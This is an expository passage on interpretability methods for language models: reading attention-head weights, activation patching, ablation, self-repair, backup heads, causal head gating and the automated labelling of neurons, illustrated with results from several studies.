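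Gould and colleagues found more structure in Pythia-1.4B's successor head than a table with a separate answer for each token. If the head were only such a table, "successor head" would be little more than a summary of its entries. The vectors that the head reads contain a shared feature for each final digit. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32", "172", "February" and "twelve". If we take the vector for "fifth", subtract the feature for 5 and add the feature for 7, the head promotes "eighth" over the other ordinals.

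This arithmetic worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers 20 to 29, and in 53 per cent for months, when the new digit was larger than the old one. It worked much worse when the new digit was smaller, because the head is generally biased towards larger values. The account is still a mechanism sketch, because the digit features don't explain that bias and couldn't steer days or letters at all.

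Reading the weights also didn't show everything the head does. On ordinary text, succession accounted for about 38 per cent of the head's improvement to prediction. The head also completed acronyms, such as "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (". The entries for acronyms are presumably in the same table, but someone who looked only at the columns for numbers and dates would miss them.

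### Scoring every head in a model

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned this kind of reading into a general method, which they call MAPS. They start with a relation $R$, such as "country to capital", and a set $D_R$ of token pairs that express it, such as (France, Paris). The head's score is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the $k$ largest entries in the first token's column:

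$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbf{1}\left[\,t \in \text{top}_k(T_{\cdot s})\,\right]$$

For most relations, $k$ is 10, or 25 in Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. They say a head "implements" a relation if it scores at least 15 per cent. With 50,000 tokens, a random column would have the right token in its top ten about once in 5,000 pairs, so 15 per cent is far above chance. It's still a lenient standard for "implements", since the head can miss 85 per cent of the countries.

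They tested 20 relations in six models. To see whether the scores predicted what heads write when the model runs, they used prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head's output promoted "London". In Llama-3.1 8B, the two measures correlated at 0.85 for capitals and 0.95 for copying names, but only 0.36 for a word's last letter. The low correlation suggests that some heads do different things depending on the context.

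Elhelo and Geva also set the highest-scoring heads to zero. In Pythia 12B, this reduced accuracy on capitals from 97 per cent to 0, while accuracy on other relations barely changed. When they removed random heads instead, accuracy on capitals was still 95 per cent. For comparatives ("fast" to "faster"), removing the highest-scoring heads also reduced accuracy on the other relations, from 92 to 63 per cent. Because these experiments removed many heads at once, they are stronger evidence that the scores can find a group of relevant heads than that any single head's label is correct.

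Many heads had several functions. In GPT-2 XL, 38 per cent of the heads that implemented at least one relation implemented relations from more than one of four broad categories (algorithmic, factual, linguistic and translation). In Llama-3.1 70B, the figure was 11 per cent.

The method can only find operations that pairs of single tokens can express. This is a particular problem in early layers, where heads may write information that only later layers use and that doesn't correspond to any word. The method also examines only the OV circuit, so it can show that a head would turn "France" into "Paris", but not when the head attends to "France".

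### Which heads can read from which

A function often depends on two heads working together, as in induction, and the weights also contain evidence of this. In GPT-2 small the residual stream has 768 dimensions, but each head can write to only a 64-dimensional subspace and form its queries from only a 64-dimensional subspace. If the subspace one head writes to is perpendicular to the one a later head forms its queries from, the first head can't directly change the second's queries, though it could still affect where the second attends by changing its keys.

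Elhage and colleagues measured such connections by multiplying the two heads' matrices and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the originals. A few strong directions can dominate this "composition score". Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, proposed a measure that ignores strength and counts only shared directions. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two sets of directions, the projection kernel is

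$$\text{PK} = \lVert U^\top U' \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the best-matching directions in the two sets. PK is 64 if the sets are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two random sets in GPT-2 small would score about $64^2/768$, or 5.3.

The measure, PK, recovered several known connections in the circuit for completing names. It was high between a head that marks the repeated name and the queries of a name mover head, and between previous-token heads and the keys of induction heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues then ranked all pairs of heads and checked how well the ranking picked out the 36 already labelled heads out of 144. For connections to queries, PK scored 0.45 and the composition score 0.23, while a random ranking would score roughly 0.25. For connections to values, which determine what the later head copies, PK scored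 only 0.29 and another measure scored 0.43. PK also missed some known connections.

PK can identify heads worth examining, although it doesn't show what they do. For example, head 7 in layer 4, which was unlabelled, had unusually high overlap with many other heads. Yamagiwa and colleagues examined its attention and found that it mostly attends from each token to itself.

Language models can now do some of this reading. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small models that predict text one character at a time. Claude could not run the models, and without their embedding or unembedding matrices it could not build a table of tokens. Its answer still included the head that does the copying in all 15 attempts. But when asked which language each model had learned, it answered "English" all 15 times, although one model had learned Python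 and another Japanese in Latin letters. Kundu concludes that Claude recognises structures like attention circuits in the weights but guesses about the training data.

### Why a head attends where it does

The QK circuit is harder to read than the OV circuit because its result depends on two positions at once. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this with a method from Anthropic called QK attribution. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, so that the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

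$$s \propto \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \left(f_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, f_j\right) + \text{remainder}$$

Here $a_i$ is how active feature $f_i$ is at the attending position, $b_j$ is how active $f_j$ is at the position that may receive attention, and the remainder covers bias terms and whatever the features don't capture. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features produced the score. The method uses the weights but also requires running the model on a particular prompt.

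One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". Part of the attention score from the second "Mary" to "Sue" came from the standard induction match between "Mary" and "the token after Mary". Another part came from a match between "name of an aunt or uncle" at both positions. The cross terms were small, so the two matches contributed to the score separately.

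Kamath and colleagues used this method to study how Haiku answers whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Some heads had a higher attention score from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others had a higher score when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence for the more obvious explanation, that Haiku recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the one in the question.

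QK attribution explains a head's attention score at one position, but not the resulting attention weight, which also depends on the scores at other positions. For example, adding 3 to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. Explaining why a head attended to one token may therefore require explaining why it didn't attend to others, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which other tokens matter.

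### One head over many kinds of text

A head with several functions can also look simple on one prompt because the prompt calls for only one of them. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an interactive tool that shows a head's attention across a broad sample of text, along with QK attributions and similar breakdowns of its output. They used it on several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

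Earlier work had found a head that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it also attends from the end of a split word to its beginning, as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the first, as from "776" to "1". The head's internal vectors for the three behaviours formed separate clusters, so Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that it has three functions. A more direct test would be to split the head into three that together reproduce its output.

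Even here, the rule suggested by the attention patterns was slightly wrong. The head appeared to handle every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried each year in turn, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

Another head was already labeled as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find whatever content the model is about to repeat and copy it. Luger and colleagues guess that this is one general function, but they haven't described it precisely enough to test.

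A third head tends to attend to the odd one out. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city 98 per cent of the time. This happens because the weights make a country's query point away from the keys of its own cities. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position, which the attention pattern alone does not show. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

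These examples make me doubt any label that rests on one task or on the visible tokens alone. The head may also be the wrong unit. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues divided a small model's attention weights into simpler pieces, which typically spanned several heads.

### How far this evidence goes

None of these readings shows that the model needs the head. For example, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied a transformer that predicts values in tables. They measured how concentrated each head's attention was with normalised entropy, which is 0 if all the attention goes to one position and 1 if it is spread evenly. On a task where the answer was $a \cdot b + c$, two of the three heads in the first layer scored 0.22. Ablating one of them changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, the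 largest effect of any head in the model, while ablating the other had almost no effect.

The study covers only one model and two artificial datasets, but its result is consistent with the one for Llama-3.1-8B, which hardly depended on its top-scoring induction head.

Evidence from the weights has the same limitation. A head's OV circuit could copy names perfectly even if the head never attends to one. But the weights provide a check that doesn't depend on the behaviour that gave the head its name, which more attention patterns from the same prompts can't do. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small were named for what they did on sentences about two people. The table $T$ is computed without any sentences, so its entries for names could easily have been small if the label were wrong. When Elhelo and Geva computed it, they found that all of these heads copy names, as do other heads outside the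 known circuit.

The check is weaker if a researcher tries many relations on hundreds of heads and reports only those that fit, because some will fit by chance. Elhelo and Geva therefore compared their threshold against heads with random weights.

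## Removing and replacing single heads

To find out whether a model uses a head, researchers change the head's output and measure how the model's answer changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the method to Paul Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most of them hardly mattered. Removing a head may have little effect because the head does nothing useful, or because other heads can do the same thing.

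### What replaces the head's output

Removing a head means replacing its output, because later components still need a vector in its place. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. This is simple, but if later layers rely on a constant part of the head's output, the zeros cause damage unrelated to the prompt.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a dataset. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes only what varies between inputs. But the average can be a vector that the head never produces. For example, if a head writes one vector after "he" and the opposite vector after "she", its average is close to zero.

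Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who argue for this method because replacing the output with zeros or an average takes the model too far from states it could actually reach. Resampling reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an output that is normal on one prompt may never occur together with the rest of the activations on another prompt.

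### Patching between two prompts

If we choose the other prompt carefully, we can test for one piece of information at a time. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in outputs from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of question. To change the language and keep the landmark, we can patch from an Italian version of the prompt. Zero ablation would erase all of this information at once.

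Patching can't detect components that do the same thing on both prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching finds the components that distinguish the two people but not those that make the model answer with a country.

Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". They can patch in either direction:

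- Corrupted to clean ("noising") tests whether the behaviour needs the head's normal output. If it does, the patch breaks the behaviour.
- Clean to corrupted ("denoising") tests whether the head's normal output is enough to bring the behaviour back.

Noising and denoising can give different answers, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt is two random words. Noising either the head or the neuron stops the circuit from producing "Prize", so both are necessary. Denoising the neuron restores "Prize", but denoising the head doesn't, because the second word is still not "Peace".

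The neuron passes the sufficiency test although it performs only the last step, because its clean output already reflects everything that earlier components did in the clean run. So a successful denoising experiment shows a point that all the relevant information passes through, which may be a small part of the circuit.

### The normalised effect on a logit difference

To measure how far a patch moves the answer, researchers usually take the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. The difference ignores components that raise both names equally, such as those that determine that the next word should be a name. The size of this difference varies from prompt to prompt, so they rescale it:

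$$E = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

$E$ is 0 if the patched model behaves as it does on the corrupted prompt and 1 if it behaves as it does on the clean one. It can also fall outside this range. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer language model, takes the absolute value of the denominator so that the sign doesn't flip on prompts the model gets wrong. Some papers reverse the scale, such as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), where 0 per cent means that the patch changed nothing.

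Take "When Ann and Tom met, Tom handed the keys to" as the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt has Ann handing over the keys, so its right answer is "Tom". With invented numbers:

| Run | Logit of "Ann" | Logit of "Tom" | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 16.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| Corrupted | 13.5 | 15.5 | −2.0 |
| Corrupted, with the head's clean output | 14.2 | 15.2 | −1.0 |
| Clean, with the head's corrupted output | 15.7 | 13.2 | 2.5 |

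Denoising the head gives $E = (-1 + 2)/(3 + 2) = 0.2$, so its clean output restores a fifth of the gap. Noising it gives $E = (2.5 + 2)/5 = 0.9$, so its corrupted output removes only a tenth. Patching this head therefore has twice as large an effect in the corrupted run as in the clean run.

A patch can also score high merely by damaging the model's computation. Suppose a patch into the corrupted run makes the logits of the two names equal. The logit difference is then 0 and $E$ is 0.4, twice the score of the head in the example, although the patch contains no information about Ann. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the two logits separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends patching unrelated states as a control.

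Researchers still trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. A head that adds 2 to a token's logit might raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have already contributed. The choice of metric can change which part of the model looks important. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the last token of the subject stood out by a factor of 4.33 when measured by probability, but only 1.22 when measured by logit difference.

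Ablating a head can improve a metric by making the model worse. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early ones. Ablating most heads other than induction heads seemed to increase this difference. Their explanation is that ablation made the model worse at ordinary prediction, which left more tokens for in-context learning to help with.

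### Direct and total effects

A head can affect the answer by writing to the logits itself or by changing what later components do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two with definitions from the theory of causation. Let $h$ be the head's normal output, $h'$ its replacement, $m$ the normal outputs of all other components, and $Y$ the logit of interest. Write $m(h')$ for what the other components output once the head's output is $h'$. Then

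$$\text{total effect} = Y(h', m(h')) - Y(h, m)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(h', m) - Y(h, m)$$

An ordinary ablation measures a head's total effect, since later components can change in response. We measure the direct effect by holding every other component at its normal output. We can calculate the direct effect by multiplying the head's output by the unembedding matrix, as long as we also hold the final layer normalisation fixed.

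The previous-token head in an induction circuit has a large total effect on the output but almost no direct effect. In path patching, researchers let a change in one component reach only one chosen later component. This can distinguish a head that works through a later head from one that writes the answer itself, which the later head then amplifies. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

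| Experiment | Question it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Ablation, or patching corrupted to clean | Does the behaviour need the head's normal output? |
| Patching clean to corrupted | Is the head's normal output enough to restore the behaviour? |
| Direct effect | How much does the head itself add to the answer? |
| Path patching | Through which later components does the head act? |

### A head that suppresses copying

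To learn what operation a head performs, researchers have to propose one and test it. One of the most thorough attempts concerns head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. This head lowers the logit of the correct name in sentences about two people, and of the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains both effects as one operation.

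Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In general, if earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, the head attends to that token and suppresses it. This reduces the model's loss overall because repeating an earlier word is often wrong. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions that the head helped most, and 80 per cent of the sample fitted this description.

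The head's weights also support this interpretation. When the head attends to a token, the OV circuit should lower that token's logit more than almost any other. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. To test the QK circuit, McDougall and colleagues used the direction that promotes a token as the query, and the token's starting vector, after the first MLP block, as the key. For 95.7 per cent of tokens, the best match was the token itself. The match was much weaker when the starting vector was used as both query and key, so the head isn't just matching similar vectors.

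They then removed everything the head does *except* copy suppression. Of the tokens that the head could attend to, they kept its output only from the 5 per cent that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From each remaining token, they kept only the part of the output that lowers that token's own logit. They compared the damage with that from ablating the head's whole direct effect:

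$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

$D$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. If ablating the head moved them by 0.100 and the restricted version moved them by 0.023, copy suppression would account for 77 per cent of the effect. McDougall and colleagues found that it accounted for 76.9 per cent on ordinary web text. Restricting only where the head reads from gave 95.2 per cent, and restricting only what it writes gave 81.1 per cent, so most of the unexplained effect is in what the head writes.

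This is much better evidence for a role than an ordinary ablation, because it tests a stated operation on text that wasn't chosen to suit it. The figure covers only the head's direct effect, although most of the head's effect on the loss is direct. The account also doesn't predict exactly when the head will suppress a token or by how much.

### Which heads learn from examples in the prompt

Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a language model can infer the task and answer "small". Induction heads were the best-known explanation for this ability. Another explanation involves function vectors, which are compact representations of a task. Researchers can extract a function vector from certain heads and add it to the residual stream, and the model then performs the task even without useful examples.

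Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens. To identify function-vector heads, they:

1. averaged each head's output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task;
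2. shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed the task;
3. patched the head's average output into the shuffled prompts, and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer.

In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads by induction score and the top 2 per cent by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other models, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. The two scores were still related. In most models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the induction heads were in the same range for function-vector score.

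Ablating induction heads can also remove heads that supply function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1 to 20 per cent of each model's heads with their averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. But in models with more than a billion parameters, the two did about equal damage once the researchers spared the heads that ranked in the top 2 per cent for function vectors. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between this ablation and the induction-head ablation grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two groups of heads mattered about equally.

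The result depends on what we mean by in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing losses early and late in a text. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though less so as models got larger. The earlier result and the new one therefore don't really conflict, because they concern different behaviours.

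The comparison is slightly uneven because Yin and Steinhardt chose one group of heads by its attention and the other by its causal effect on prompts with examples. They chose and tested the heads on separate tasks, but we would still expect heads that help with 26 such tasks to help with others. The study does show convincingly that a high induction score is a poor predictor of which heads are needed for these tasks.

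They also followed the heads through training in the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider whether these heads do both jobs, with their induction scores falling only because their attention becomes more varied. They object that function-vector heads without a notable induction score still matter a great deal. This shows that a head can supply function vectors without doing induction, but not that any particular head stopped doing induction. In OLMoE, one head's induction score collapsed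 while induction still depended on it, so a falling score may not mean that a head has stopped doing induction. Ablating the changed heads on repeated text, at several points in training, would test more directly whether they had stopped.

### A gate for every head

Removing heads one at a time, or in groups that share a label, tests only a few of the possible combinations. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead adjust all the heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G$ between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on), then train the gates to make the right answers more likely while keeping the model's weights fixed.

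This alone wouldn't identify the important heads, because a gate might stay near 1 simply because the head makes no difference. So Nam and colleagues train the gates twice from the same starting point. In one run they add a slight pressure to keep heads on, which gives $G^+$, and in the other a slight pressure to turn them off, which gives $G^-$. Gates that make no difference to the task follow the pressure:

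| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facilitating: the head helps | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering: the head hurts | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant: the head makes no difference | high | low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ |

They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On a syntax task, 63.0 per cent of heads scored at least 0.5 for irrelevance and 25.6 per cent did so for facilitation. On mathematics, the figures were 39.0 and 52.6 per cent. Switching individual heads on and off changed performance in the direction expected from their roles.

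But the roles changed when Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random seeds. On syntax, 68 to 73 per cent of heads were facilitating in at least one of ten runs, depending on the model, but at most 1.5 per cent were facilitating in all ten. Roles were more consistent on mathematics, where 18 to 38 per cent of heads were facilitating in every run. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. For example, head B may be irrelevant when head A is on but essential when A is off.

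Comparing the "any" and "all" figures exaggerates the variation, because one unusual run out of ten can change either figure. Some of the variation may also come from how the gates were trained. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat the roles as fixed. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026), which uses the same gates to study overconfident errors, describes heads that stay on despite the pressure to turn off as necessary for the task. If the model can still do the task when another run turns the same head off, the head is necessary only given how the other gates are set.

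Nam and colleagues also trained gates to preserve a model's ability to do a task from examples while destroying its ability to do the same task from instructions, or the reverse. They trained the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. For turning singular nouns into plurals, gates meant to remove instruction-following reduced accuracy with instructions from 98 per cent to 0, while accuracy with examples fell only from 98 to 92 per cent. Gates with the opposite aim reduced accuracy with examples to 0 but also cut accuracy with instructions to 21 per cent. So the two abilities use partly different heads, and how well we can separate them depends on the task. As Nam and colleagues acknowledge, the gates identify which heads matter but don't show what those heads compute.

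### Why single ablations can mislead

A head's effect depends on the other heads. For example, suppose heads A and B together produce a logit difference of 4, and the difference is 0 when both are removed.

| Arrangement | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Both heads are needed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each head adds 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

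If either head is enough for the behaviour, removing them one at a time makes neither seem to matter. If both are needed, each appears to be responsible for the whole behaviour, and the single effects add up to twice the joint effect. The single effects sum to the joint effect only when the heads contribute independently. Patching from clean to corrupted reverses the results in the first two rows, so restoring one head brings back the full 4 when either is enough and does nothing when both are needed.

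In a real model, the second head may also change what it does when the first is removed, which is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements because single ones gave noisy results. Then they measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

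In most layers, ablation did less damage than the loss of the layer's direct effect alone would cause, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt later ones. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues call this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

Late MLP blocks also reduced the damage. They normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer no longer promoted that answer. In the middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, can't be the cause that some researchers had suspected, because the model was trained without it.

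Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect by removing single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head takes away a direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many later-layer heads in several model families.

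The repair after removing a head was partial on average and very uneven. The model could make up for almost all of the loss of a head on one token and hardly any of it on the next, and sometimes it did better without the head. We therefore can't correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a standard factor.

Some of this repair doesn't involve any other component taking over the head's work. The final layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so $S$ falls to $S'$ and the model scales up everything that is left:

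$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

$\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 to it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The rescaling adds $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$, and the lost contribution subtracts $1.02 \times 0.5 = 0.51$. The logit falls by only 0.21, even though no other head or neuron has changed its output.

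Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, a figure they treat as a rough guide. The type of ablation matters because replacing a head's output with zeros can greatly change the size of the residual stream. For one head in the last attention layer of a small Pythia model, zero ablation sometimes raised the right token's logit even when the head had been contributing to it. Holding the normalisation fixed during an ablation avoids this.

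Copy suppression also causes self-repair. When McDougall and colleagues removed the heads that copy the right name in GPT-2 small, the suppressing heads had less to suppress, so they lowered that name's logit less. This accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair on the task. This repair is a side effect of what the suppressing heads normally do, so we don't need to suppose that training gave them the function of repairing damage. When the usual heads stop copying the name, other heads, called backup name movers, attend more to it and copy it.

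### Finding the backups

A backup head that does nothing in the intact model is hard to find. Its output may be negligible and removing it changes nothing, which is also true of an irrelevant head. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that scores based on a head's activation, its gradient and its single ablation can fail to distinguish the two. (The weights might still do so, since the OV circuit of a dormant name-copying head would copy names.)

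Their method compares the effect of removing a head before and after removing a chosen primary set $P$:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, with } P \text{ already removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed from the intact model})$$

$\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the model's logits change, with more weight on tokens to which the model originally assigned high probability. A head scores 0 if it is irrelevant both before and after the primary heads are removed, or if it matters equally in both cases. A backup head scores highly because it matters only after the primary heads are removed.

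They tested this on GPT-2 small's circuit for completing names, where earlier work had found three primary name mover heads and eight backups. Removing the three primary heads reduced the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so the circuit is close to the "either is enough" row of the table.

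The method ranked the other 141 heads without information about which were backups. Its AUC was 0.941, meaning that a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head about 94 per cent of the time. The best score computed on the intact model had an AUC of 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their earlier effect, gave 0.758. The AUC fell to about 0.40 when the primary set was replaced with other sets of three heads, matched for depth and for the damage caused by removing them, so the method was responding to the loss of the name movers in particular rather than to damage in general.

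To check that these heads did the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the primary name movers and held the top eight heads at their normal outputs so that they couldn't compensate. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the eight known backups and 0.27 when they held random heads. The list of known backups may therefore be missing some heads that contribute.

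Adding the top eight heads to the primary circuit also made it respond more like the full model when the name movers were removed, reducing the gap between the two responses from 0.47 to 0.24. The heads chosen by the simpler ranking, by effect after removal, reduced the gap further, to 0.18. But removing those heads changed the model's output in a way that resembled the loss of the known backups much less, which shows that a set of heads can match the size of an effect without being the heads that normally produce it.

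The method needs a primary set of heads to start from, so it can't find a mechanism whose primary heads are unknown. It also did much worse elsewhere. In 12 tests on four kinds of head, Gong and colleagues compared its ranking with how much repair each head actually carried out. The rank correlation averaged only 0.123, though it was positive in 11 of the tests.

### From a head's effect to its role

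If removing a head changes the answer, that shows the head is causally relevant only on those prompts and with the other heads in place. If the answer doesn't change, we can conclude much less, because other components may have compensated for the missing head. A large direct effect with a small total effect is a sign of this. Rushing and Nanda ask whether such a head is irrelevant, or important but backed up. That depends on whether we are asking what the head does or whether the model needs it, since the head may well produce the answer in the intact model even though the model could manage without it.

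Self-repair is less of a problem for deciding which heads belong in a circuit than for measuring how much each one matters. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads usually have far larger effects than the rest, so ablation can still identify them even when later components make up for much of the loss. Heads near the cut-off are harder to classify, because the amount of repair varies from head to head. Rushing and Nanda also report anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, which would make single ablations more reliable for them than for name movers.

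The label "backup name mover" describes when a head acts, which can be mistaken for a difference in what it does. Researchers first took the backups to be a different kind of component from the primary name movers, but on more varied text, some of them copy names without any ablation. Both groups may therefore perform the same operation, with the backups' behavior on one type of sentence depending on whether certain other heads are present. On those sentences, ablating only the backups would suggest that they have no role, and ablating them together with the primary name movers would suggest that their role is repair. Researchers had to examine what the heads attend to and write on other text to find out that they copy names.

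## Assigning functions to individual neurons

An MLP neuron looks easier to label than an attention head because it has a single activation at each token position and adds one fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the residual stream. But models have many more neurons than heads (GPT-2 XL has about 300,000 neurons and 1,200 heads), so researchers have mostly used other language models to label the neurons.

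### Writing a label and scoring it

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL:

1. They ran GPT-2 XL on a large body of text and collected the passages on which a neuron activated most strongly.
2. GPT-4 read these passages and wrote a short description of what they had in common, such as "days of the week".
3. GPT-4 then received only the description and some further passages, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token.
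4. The neuron's score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 per cent, scored 0.8 or more. Bills and colleagues considered a description scoring above this level to account for most of a neuron's strongest activations.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the descriptions of 300 of these best-described neurons in both directions. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing things that fitted each description, and the neuron fired on 64 per cent of those things on average. In ordinary text, only 50 per cent of the words on which a neuron fired fitted its description. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

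A description can score well despite such errors because the score used only ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron fires only on "2000". The five strongest passages all contain "2000", so the mistake can show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5 per cent.

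Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, which is a demanding standard for a description based on the strongest activations. This could explain why neurons fired on words that their descriptions didn't cover, but not why a "days of the week" neuron didn't fire on "Thursday".

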